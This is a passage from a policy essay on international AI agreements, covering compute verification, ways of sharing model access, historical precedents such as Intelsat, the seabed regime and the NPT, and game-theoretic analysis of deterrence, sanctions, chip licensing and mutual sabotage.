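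A ratio also requires each state to reveal more than a ceiling does, because under a ceiling a state only has to show that its total is below 4.5 million. Guarantee processors might reduce the problem by adding up a state's chips without revealing where they are. But they can count only the devices they are attached to, so inspectors would still have to check older stocks.

### Research that leaves few traces

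Inspectors can count chips accurately and still miss a lead in algorithms. Searching for a better algorithm may take much less compute than a large training run, so satellites and power meters may detect little of it.

Most of the available evidence comes from what people say and do. Inspectors could interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, and notice when well-known scientists stop publishing or change employers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that only two, both from MIRI, include monitoring researchers' employment. Inspectors might learn from such monitoring that a secret project exists, but they would probably not learn how much more efficient its new methods are.

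Inspectors could try to measure efficiency by asking each side to train a small model to an agreed score and counting the FLOP used. The result would cover only the methods each side chose to use in the test. To learn about other methods, inspectors would need access to the research itself, which a state has most reason to protect. IFP describes a possible compromise in which a trusted AI system would examine the secret material, report only whether a party had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. The two sides would first have to agree on an AI system that neither could manipulate, and IFP does not consider the technology mature.

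## Sharing access instead of holding the leader back

An agreement can narrow the gap by requiring the leader to share what it has instead of slowing down. Part of the appeal is that a follower can easily tell whether it has received a working model, whereas inspectors may never find a secret algorithm. The follower still wouldn't know whether the leader had kept something better for itself, so sharing reduces the need for inspections without removing it.

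Most states have no frontier AI to limit. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes their choice as one between dependency and weakness. A state that relies on American or Chinese systems gives the owners of those systems leverage over it, while a state that avoids them may fall behind in productivity, science and war. Whether shared access avoids both problems depends largely on who can revoke it.

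### Who can switch it off

| Arrangement | What the receiving state gets | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Answers from a model on the provider's servers | The provider or its government, at any time |
| Open weights | The model itself | Nobody, for models already released |
| Controlled deployment | A locked copy on its own secured chips | Nobody, or whoever approves the chips' updates |
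| Escrow | A copy that a third party releases | The third party, until the release |
| Share of revenue | Money | The payer or its government |
| Joint project | A vote, and access on the project's terms | Whoever controls the votes, buildings and switches |

AI already spreads through markets. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes this from deliberate efforts to share AI's benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) accepts that markets might make such efforts redundant. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models, hundreds of millions of times in total, and the price of using AI is falling. But in early 2025, a year of ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries.

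Subsidies could lower the price, but the provider would keep control. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could copy the data that foreign users send to its models, make the service worse or cut it off. A company can switch suppliers if that happens, but citizens have no other tax office or public hospital to use if their government has built its services on a foreign model.

Open weights solve this problem for existing models, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Licences may still restrict its use, and Llama's bars most military applications. Open models also lag behind the best closed ones. Abecassis and colleagues estimated the gap in 2025 at about three months on some abilities and more than six months overall. They expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing weights as models become more dangerous, so a state that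 relies on open models may not receive newer ones.

Controlled deployment would give the receiver a copy that it can use but not read. It relies on flexHEGs and would work roughly as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the model so that only particular flexHEG devices can decrypt it.
2. The receiving state keeps those devices in its own data centres.
3. The devices run the model and keep the receiver's questions and answers private.
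4. The weights never leave the devices in readable form, and the receiver cannot remove the model's safeguards.

Petrie and colleagues call the result "irrevocable private black box access". But if the devices need regular updates to keep working and the leader must approve them, the leader can disable the shared model by refusing to sign the next update. To prevent this, the parties could include the shared model in a baseline of workloads that later updates cannot forbid. However, a device that can run the model forever without updates also keeps any security flaw discovered later.

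Irrevocable access would help with the commitment problem because the follower would not have to rely on the leader's promises. Aarne and Petrie suggest that controlled transfers of technology might also help with commitment problems that have little to do with AI. But a locked copy guarantees only a minimum level of capability. If the leader stops sharing, the follower's model will become outdated, and the follower will have learned little about how to build a better one.

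Under escrow, the leader would have to deposit the weights of each new model with a third party, which would give the followers access before or shortly after the leader began using it. Any delay in access matters more if AI research speeds up. If a new model appears every six months and followers receive it two months after the leader starts using it, they are a generation behind a third of the time. If a new model appears every two months, the same delay means they are always a generation behind.

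The leader could also deposit a weaker model than the one it uses. To detect this, the third party would have to compare the deposited weights with those running on the leader's chips, which would require much of the inspection that sharing was meant to avoid.

### Sharing money

Money is more flexible than access, since a government can spend it on AI, chips or anything else. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a sizeable fraction of world output. The idea is that companies will be more willing to promise this while such profits still seem remote.

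Such a promise can be weak. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Governments could tax AI profits and spend the revenue abroad, but only five of 31 rich countries met the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can. Shareholders have stronger legal claims than recipients of aid. But those claims depend on the laws of the state where the company is based, and the proposal includes measures to reduce the risk that this state expropriates shareholders.

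Iran's experience with nuclear fuel shows that owning part of a shared project does not guarantee access to what it produces. In the 1970s the Shah's government acquired an indirect share of about 10% in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment consortium with a plant in France. Iran stopped its payments after the 1979 revolution, and when it later asked for enriched uranium, France refused. The two governments eventually settled the financial dispute, but Iran never received the fuel. Iranian officials have since cited the episode as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

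Sharing revenue can narrow differences in wealth, but it does little to prevent domination, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could stop paying and the others could not make it resume.

### A project that several states own

Intelsat is the closest precedent for a joint project in a technology with both commercial and strategic value. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built a global system of communications satellites alone. In 1964 it instead founded Intelsat with European states, Canada, Japan and Australia, because it wanted to beat the Soviet Union in the contest for influence in developing countries and needed other states to build or accept ground stations.

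Members invested capital and paid for their use of the system. In return they received satellite service, a profit on their investment and free access to all the project's inventions and technical data. Votes depended on use, so the United States began with about 60%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed another 12.5% of the votes, so at least some European members had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, the extra requirement for some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%, which was exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia.

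Intelsat delivered most of what its founders had promised. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969. When permanent agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973, they capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the country used the system. The United States had expected to lose influence then and had accepted this in exchange for a quick deal and control over the early decisions. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for over a decade before regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took much of its business. Its members privatised it in 2001.

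The 40% cap limited votes but did not restrict each member's own technology. Armed forces ran separate classified satellites, and American export rules restricted what Intelsat could learn from them. This is a serious weakness in the precedent, because the AI that a rival fears most would be the hardest to bring into a shared project.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model in a draft treaty, which it presents as a rough first attempt. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights or deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. The other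 eight founders would together hold 15% of the equity. If all equity carried votes, the nine founders would have 67% of the votes, just over the threshold. Major decisions would therefore need support from both the United States and its partners.

The draft includes physical checks in case the United States breaks the rules. It places half the data centres outside the country and gives the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require six of the nine. Forethought thinks most of the benefit comes from giving the other countries influence over a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day.

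Such a project would limit the American lead over American allies but probably increase the group's lead over everyone else. The draft calls for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, partly so that the project is far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. Outsiders that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive cheap but restricted access, trading rights, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the equity. The draft reserves 10% of the equity for these countries, with half split equally among them and half split by population. If every country outside the nine qualified, China would get just under 1%. China could apply to join but could not be a founder.

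Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes a stricter monopoly, with a single facility for advanced AI and a moratorium everywhere else. Like Forethought's project, it would prevent one member from dominating the others only if members followed the organisation's internal rules. If one member took over the organisation, no rival project would exist to oppose it.

Countries without frontier AI could also form their own group. Abecassis and colleagues recommend this to "bridge powers", states with considerable talent and money that are each too small to keep up alone. In the October 2025 data they use, the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them, a ratio of almost 14:1. Five planned European sites with more than 100,000 chips each would help a lot, but they would mostly use American-designed chips, and the American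 total will also have grown by the time they open.

Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, close to the more than €20 billion that the EU has committed to AI infrastructure. They don't think the group needs to match American spending, citing DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes researchers who have moved to American laboratories, and it doesn't show how many of them would leave.

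Even a group that stayed somewhat behind would make its members less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers, because they would have an alternative if one cut them off. It might also share access to its models more reliably than a single state would. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold a model from everyone else.

### The seabed

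Diplomats faced a similar problem in the 1970s with the metals on the deep seabed. The seabed beyond national jurisdiction was supposed to be the "common heritage of mankind", but only companies from a few industrial states had the technology to mine it, and they might take the best sites before anyone else was ready. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea set up the International Seabed Authority to license mining, and a public company, the Enterprise, to mine on behalf of all states.

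One rule reserved sites for latecomers. A company applying for a site had to propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value and hand over its data on both. The Authority would then choose one part for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company did not know which part it would keep, so it had good reason to divide the area fairly.

A second rule required each contractor to make its mining technology available to the Enterprise on request, on "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions", if the Enterprise could not buy anything equally good on the open market. A contractor could use technology owned by someone else only if the owner promised in writing to make it available to the Enterprise on the same terms. Developing countries that applied to mine a reserved site had the same rights as the Enterprise.

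A third rule limited each state's share of mining sites. The Authority could not approve a new site for mining metal nodules if the sponsoring state already held sites covering 2% of the unreserved international seabed, or if its sites would cover more than 30% of a circle of 400,000 square kilometres around the new one. The second limit stopped a state from taking most of a rich area while staying within its global share. An AI agreement that limits a state's share of all compute might also need a separate limit on its share of the newest chips.

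President Reagan announced in 1982 that the United States would not sign the convention, and compulsory technology transfer was one of his objections. Other industrial states had similar complaints. Governments later revised the regime through the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI of the UNCLOS* (1994), which set aside the article on technology transfer and required mining to follow "sound commercial principles". The UN General Assembly attributed the change to political and economic developments, including "a growing reliance on market principles". The agreement kept the reserved sites and the limit on each state's share.

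The regime has achieved little so far. By 2025, the Authority had approved about 30 exploration contracts but none for commercial mining, and the Enterprise had never mined anything. Nauru and Tonga sponsored contractors in reserved areas, but both contractors were subsidiaries of a Canadian company. Reserving the sites kept them available to developing countries but did not give those countries the ability to mine them.

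The rule that required companies to hand over what made them competitive failed, but the other rule survived because it cost them less. An applicant that lost half its area lost only the money spent exploring it. A similar rule for AI would be much harder to get accepted, because a developer that had to build two equal data centres and let an international body choose one would lose half its investment.

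Another security objection to sharing seabed technology was that deep-ocean equipment might help a navy find submarines. UNCLOS Debate's *Technology Transfer* calls this objection a myth, noting that Article 302 of the convention lets a state withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests. A similar exemption might defeat the purpose of an AI treaty, because a government could claim it for almost any frontier model.

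### Orbits and nuclear fuel

Satellites in geostationary orbit stay above the same point on the equator, and those using the same frequencies have to keep some distance apart. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, normally gives priority to whoever registers a position first. Developing countries feared that the best positions would be gone by the time they could afford satellites. At a 1988 conference they obtained a plan, now Appendix 30B of the ITU's Radio Regulations, which gives every member a position with a fixed amount of bandwidth to cover its territory.

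The ITU provided the positions, but many members have never launched a satellite to use them. The leading states accepted the plan partly because it covered newer frequency bands and left the bands that existing satellites used under the old rules. Tonga applied for 16 positions outside the plan around 1990, settled for fewer after protests, and leased some to foreign companies, which earned it money but did not give it the technology.

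An AI treaty could likewise reserve a share of each year's chip production for countries that are not yet ready to buy. This would preserve their right to buy later, but it would not protect them from domination while they cannot use it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a more explicit bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and Article IV confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear energy. It also obliged all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. Many states received research reactors, training and power plants. They had more trouble obtaining equipment to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, because the same equipment can make material for a bomb as well as reactor fuel.

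In 1974 India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used heavy water from the United States. Exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightening their controls. Article IV allows such controls because it does not require a supplier to sell any particular technology.

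The IAEA set up its fuel bank to give states reliable access to enriched uranium without spreading enrichment plants. Donors contributed about $150 million, and by the end of 2019 the agency had filled a store in Kazakhstan with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for one full load of a large reactor. A state that meets the IAEA's safeguards conditions can buy from the bank if political events cut off its normal supply. The IAEA, rather than any supplier state, decides whether to release the uranium.

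No state had drawn on the bank by 2025. This could mean that the commercial market works well, that the bank deters suppliers from cutting anyone off, or that governments worried about supply do not consider one reactor load worth much. The bank did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment.

A model bank would have one advantage over a fuel bank, since any number of states could use a stored model without depleting it. But a model might be outdated in months, while uranium remains useful for decades, so the leader would have to keep depositing new models. The bank could not replace any that the leader withheld.

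### Spreading the plants

The oldest of these plans, the Acheson–Lilienthal report on atomic energy, came closest to balancing power directly. A group of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal wrote it in March 1946 for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. The consultants judged that inspections alone could not prevent states from secretly diverting nuclear material. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, while states carried out safer activities under licence.

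The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that a strategic balance remained even if the agreement collapsed. A state could seize the plants on its territory, but the seizure would be obvious, and the other states would have plants on theirs. The state would also need time to turn what it had seized into bombs, so the others would have warning without having to trust its government.

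Forethought's draft also spreads data centres across countries, but less evenly. The United States would host 50% of the project's compute, and if the eight other founders split the rest equally, each would host just over 6%. The kill switches and divided weights would have to make up for this imbalance. A project designed on the principle of the 1946 report would put much more of its compute outside the United States, and some of it in China.

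No state ever built the system. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, but the American plan let the United States keep them until controls were in place. The Soviet Union also had its own bomb programme and would have had to open its territory to outsiders. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December. The negotiations produced no agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

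The plan also relied on a technical safeguard that was weaker than it first appeared. The consultants thought that operators could "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in other isotopes, so that states could use it in reactors but not easily in weapons. However, a state with an enrichment plant can reverse this for uranium, and denaturing does not dependably prevent the use of plutonium in weapons. Safeguards on a shared AI model might fail in the same way if the recipient learned how to undo them.

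### Whether sharing spreads the danger

Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Sharing chips and training methods is riskier than sharing answers from a model, because the recipient can use them to build an AI system without safeguards. Sharing could also intensify competition by bringing more developers close to the frontier.

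Controlled deployment is a good reply when the danger comes from terrorists or criminals. The receiving government could let its citizens use the model, but they could not copy it or remove its restrictions. The reply is less convincing when the danger comes from the receiving government itself. That government's use is private, so it could try millions of ways to get around the safeguards without the provider noticing. It could also try to break into one of the devices and steal the weights.

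The parties could share some abilities and withhold others, for example by providing a model that helps with medicine and engineering but not with weapons. This would reduce the risk but leave the provider with a military advantage, which a relative limit is supposed to prevent. Followers would therefore most want the leader to share or give up the most dangerous abilities. For these abilities, an absolute limit on both sides may be safer than equal access.

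### The same model on fewer chips

Like a cap on capability, sharing access leaves the state with more chips able to run more copies. It still narrows this gap more than one might expect, because it frees the chips the follower would have used for training. Abecassis and colleagues explain that the computing power needed to train a model does not depend on how many people use it, while the computing power needed to run it grows with use. A small developer therefore has to use a much larger fraction of its chips for training.

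Suppose that the leader has 75 units of compute and the follower 15, and that training a frontier model takes up 10 units.

| Arrangement | Leader's compute for running models | Follower's compute for running models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains its own model | 65 | 5 | 13:1 |
| The leader trains a model and shares it | 65 | 15 | 4.3:1 |
| The leader also transfers 15 units of chips | 50 | 30 | 1.7:1 |

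Sharing the model cuts the ratio by two-thirds without transferring any chips. But the follower gives up the experience of training frontier models, so it becomes more dependent on the leader. It could keep a small training programme as insurance, though this would use some of the compute it had saved.

The remaining 4.3:1 lead would also let the leader do AI research about twice as fast as the other side, on Gan's assumption about diminishing returns to compute. Both sides would benefit as long as the leader shared its results promptly, but if it stopped sharing, it would pull ahead from a strong position.

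To reduce that risk, the parties could combine model sharing with a cap on compute or a transfer of chips. Dennis and colleagues discuss shared pools of compute and subsidised access to cloud services. Cloud access is easy to adjust, which also makes it easy to withdraw. Chips in the receiver's own country are more secure, but they are of limited use without engineers, data and electricity.

### What the developer gets in return

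Companies spend billions on AI because they expect to profit from being ahead, so they might invest less if they had to share every model. Dennis and colleagues point out that taking resources away from leading developers could delay inventions that would have benefited the recipients too. People who want AI to advance more slowly might welcome such a delay, but companies and their governments would not.

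Other countries could pay developers to share access. Intelsat's members earned a return on their investment, and even the original seabed rules promised contractors commercial terms. Based on Abecassis and colleagues' projections, a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028. Ten countries could cover half of that for $330 million each. But developers also pay for researchers, failed experiments and data centres, and they expect future profits on top of their costs.

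Controlled deployment would protect more of those profits than the seabed rules did, since the developer would hand over a locked product and keep its methods secret. But if use on another state's devices were fully private, the developer could not look for attempts to distil the model, as a company can when it serves a model from its own servers. The devices could limit how much output the receiver exported, though a strict limit would also hinder ordinary work.

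The parties would also have to agree on a price. The seabed convention could refer to fair commercial terms because mining equipment had a market. A frontier model that only one state can supply has no competitive price, and a follower might pay almost anything to avoid falling permanently behind. If the treaty let the leader set the price, the duty to share could become another source of the leader's power, so an arbitrator or an agreed formula would have to set the price instead.

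## What deters a party from breaking out

A state that signs a limit on AI might still gain by breaking it in secret. It will comply only if it expects to lose more from getting caught than it would gain from getting away with it. Inspections alone cannot ensure that, because the other parties also need a response they would actually carry out and enough time to do so before the breakout becomes decisive.

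### A game with four payoffs

Gan combines these conditions in a game between a leader and a follower that have agreed to pause AI development. Each government either pauses or secretly advances. Surviving is worth 1 to each of them, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally if both pause or both advance. Pausing lowers a state's payoff by 0.2, and developing AI lowers it by 0.8. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

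| What the state does | What its rival does | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances | Pauses and does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing whatever its rival does (3.2 rather than 2.5 if the rival holds back, 1.0 rather than 0.6 if it advances), so both advance and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they held back.

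Now suppose that monitors discover breakouts at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the response window is w months. They then discover a breakout in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other state restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2,

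which simplifies to

m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w ≈ 0.383 / w.

With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. At that rate, monitors have only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, but this is enough to deter a party that risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7. A government that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

The two states also have to be willing to pay for the monitoring, which costs each of them 27 × m in the example. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each than racing, with 0.9 coming from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the money saved on development. Neither will therefore accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056 findings a month. Monitoring within that limit could make cheating worse on average than complying, but a breakout with a 12-month window would succeed about half the time even at the limit.

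### Why the example agreement expires

The deterrence condition and the ceiling on spending can both hold only if the response window is at least 0.383 / 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months. For a breakout by the follower, Gan sets the window equal to the catch-up time, which is 12 months when the pause begins. Neither side's models improve during the pause, but both sides keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months, so the later the follower breaks out, the faster it catches up.

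| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost to each state | Value of cooperating after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the last column falls to 1.0, the value of racing. Monitors could still deter a breakout after that, but both governments would rather race than accept the monitoring required. The gap between their models has not changed, so a government that watched only the gap would get no warning. A fixed standard for detection would also fail, because discovering a breakout after ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

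Halving the cost of monitoring doubles the ceiling, so a window of 3.4 months is enough and the agreement holds until month 31.8. The example stops there only because the pause ends at month 36, and a follower that broke out later could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If the cost doubles instead, the states need a window of almost 14 months, so the agreement never starts. Slow responses also shorten the agreement, which holds only until month 14.8 if the leader takes one month to restart and until month 10.9 if it takes two.

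Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, without evidence for them, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The game also leaves out false alarms and counts only the money spent on monitoring, whereas Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections reveal secrets. Even with monitoring, both states could still race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

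The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact date. In this model the window shrinks only because compute grows, so a freeze on new chips would stop it from shrinking. This is another argument for the freeze on data centres and chip factories that Forethought prefers. Gan instead suggests requiring both states to do the same amount of safety research during the pause. If that cut the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, cooperation would be worth more to both states, and the agreement would last until month 25.5.

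### Closer rivals are harder to police

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is the most important result for a limit on relative advantage. The monitoring would cost each state about 2.3, more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the states could start an agreement, but Gan's formulas imply that it would last only about five months.

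| Follower's research speed, relative to the leader's | Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from the leader | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Agreement holds until month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 | Never starts |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 | Never starts |

All five followers start six months behind, but those that rely on their own research do not slow down as the gap closes, and they speed up as they add chips.

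If two states are exactly level, the one that breaks out takes the lead at once. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. An agreement between equals could hold until month 12.4 if a breakout became decisive only after making as much progress as the first 12 months of full-speed development, but it could never start if six months' worth were enough. Parity is therefore workable only if small leads are fairly harmless, and Fearon believes roughly this about small leads between nuclear states.

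A treaty that narrows the gap by giving the follower chips reduces the follower's fear of domination, but it also leaves the leader less time to respond if the follower cheats. Negotiators would therefore need cheaper monitoring before they equalised compute.

Expectations about who would win a race also affect how long the agreement holds. The baseline assumes that each state would end up with half of the strategic control. If the leader expected 60%, cooperation would be worth less to the follower, the follower would be more tempted to cheat, and the agreement would hold only until month 2.9. If the leader expected 45%, it would hold until month 25.7.

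### Going back to the race

The only punishment in Gan's game is that the other state resumes racing. This requires no court or permission, but it deters a breakout only if the injured state would carry it out. In the example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6.

That preference depends on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe when both states race were above about 53% instead of 40%, and everything else stayed the same, racing would be worth less than waiting. The injured state would then do better to wait, and a state that knew this could cheat without fearing retaliation. Gan finds the same problem when he uses the risks from the scenario behind his model, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The threat to restart the race is then not credible until six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and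 the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days.

The danger that gives states a reason to sign an agreement can also weaken the threat that keeps them from breaking it. This is probably the best argument for having another punishment available.

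Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic on the basis of a simpler model. They set the value of preserving the present balance at 1 and the value of winning the race at U, and count both defeat and catastrophe as 0. If P is the chance of catastrophe in a race and W is the chance that the first state to defect wins when there is no catastrophe, defecting pays only if

U × (1 − P) × W > 1.

With U = 1.5 and P = 10%, the defector would need at least a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think that monitors could detect a defection fast enough to make such odds very unlikely. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to U. If winning is worth twice as much as the present balance (U = 2), a 56% chance is enough. They also concede that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than their model implies. Finally, they assume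 that the other state always responds to a defection, but that assumption fails in Gan's more dangerous scenario.

### Sanctions

Governments could answer minor violations with the usual forms of diplomatic and economic pressure. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo mentions tariffs, extra export controls and even excluding a country from the next Olympics as ways to respond to a rival's research that is worrying but not terrifying.

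Chips are the obvious target for a stronger response. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the supply of top AI hardware is easy to disrupt, and that a powerful state could cut it off for months or even years. But a cheat would still have the chips it had already installed. Judging by Gan's model, slowing the supply would achieve little within a response window. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader has a larger effect, lengthening it to 14.9 months.

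Sanctions therefore suit a slow dispute, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, better than a breakout. The United States also has fewer new sanctions to threaten China with, since it already restricts chip exports there. Promising to lift those controls, and to restore them after a violation, might encourage compliance more than threatening to add to them.

### Switching off each other's chips

A mutual veto on compute would act faster. Each bloc's chips would need regular licences from the other. Aarne and Petrie describe this as a less explosive version of mutual sabotage and value it mainly as bargaining power for a lagging state. It would also work against a breakout on any chip whose lock still worked.

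Much depends on which states must sign a chip's licence. If every major state has to sign each renewal, any one of them can extract concessions from the rest by threatening to refuse. If a single signature is enough, a state could secretly renew an older, looser set of rules for its own data centres. With three blocs and majority voting, two could combine against the third. A partial remedy would be a permanent minimum, so that a chip without a licence could still perform small computations or run models that the parties had already approved. Another would be to apply the veto only to chips used for research, so that a diplomatic dispute did not shut down hospitals. Both remedies depend on hardware that can distinguish these uses, and Aarne and Petrie expect a permanent minimum to be very hard to implement in early versions.

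Licence length creates another dilemma. If licences last three months, a refusal to renew them could take up to three months to stop every chip. Adding a three-month delay to Gan's example would cut the life of the agreement from almost 19 months to about seven. With shorter licences, a refusal would stop the chips sooner, but any breakdown in communication would become an emergency.

The worst case for an agreement that locks chips is that a state finds a way to unlock its own and then refuses to sign for anyone else's, so it can race while its rivals' chips sit idle. Mainly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, since the other states could start racing again as soon as they detected the cheating. They make an exception if even very brief cheating would be decisive, because a lock that holds would then be worth more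 than the ability to respond quickly.

### Sabotage

States can also threaten to wreck a rival's AI project, with or without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang named this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that no major power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that large data centres are hard to hide or defend. States would therefore spy on each other's projects and disable any that looked like a bid for dominance, starting with cyberattacks and escalating to missile strikes if necessary.

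The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotaging a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They would have states discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, follow an agreed series of escalating responses, and leave their own projects visible and vulnerable to rivals. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out fully autonomously.

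Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, questioned MAIM's parallel with nuclear weapons, partly because states could not count on reliable retaliation or on knowing who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, since an anonymous attack stops a project as well as one whose source is known.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raise a harder objection. If the penalty for racing is losing the project, and the way to avoid the penalty is to give up the project, a state has little to lose by trying. Under Gan's payoffs, a state gets 2.5 by complying and 1.0 in a race. If sabotage left a cheat with 2.5 instead of 1.0, any chance of escaping detection would make cheating worthwhile.

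Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it fails to deter a determined state. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. That is plausible, but it means sabotage would delay a breakout more than discourage one. To deter a state, the attackers would have to destroy more than it gained by cheating, for instance by damaging chips that it owned lawfully before it cheated.

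The two sides also disagree about how fast an intelligence recursion would be. David Abecassis has argued that it could finish within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years, and that if it turned out to be faster, transparency would let states enforce earlier red lines.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

Under Plan A, the agreement would include a threat to destroy the chips built during the slowdown if the deal collapses. The plan's backers call this mutually assured compute destruction. They worry that these chips would otherwise make any later race much faster.

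Kokotajlo describes two methods and recommends both. In the first, each country's chips would need a regular code from the other country to keep working. In the second, which is deliberately crude, the United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could send in troops to seize the other's data centres. Staff would presumably destroy the chips first, so nobody would end up with them. Kokotajlo considers such a seizure much less likely to start a world war than a missile attack on data centres in Northern Virginia.

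Using either method would seriously harm the attacker, because the other side would respond in kind. He regards that as an advantage, because a government would not destroy a rival's data centres over a tariff but might do so to stop a project that it believed would soon let the rival conquer it.

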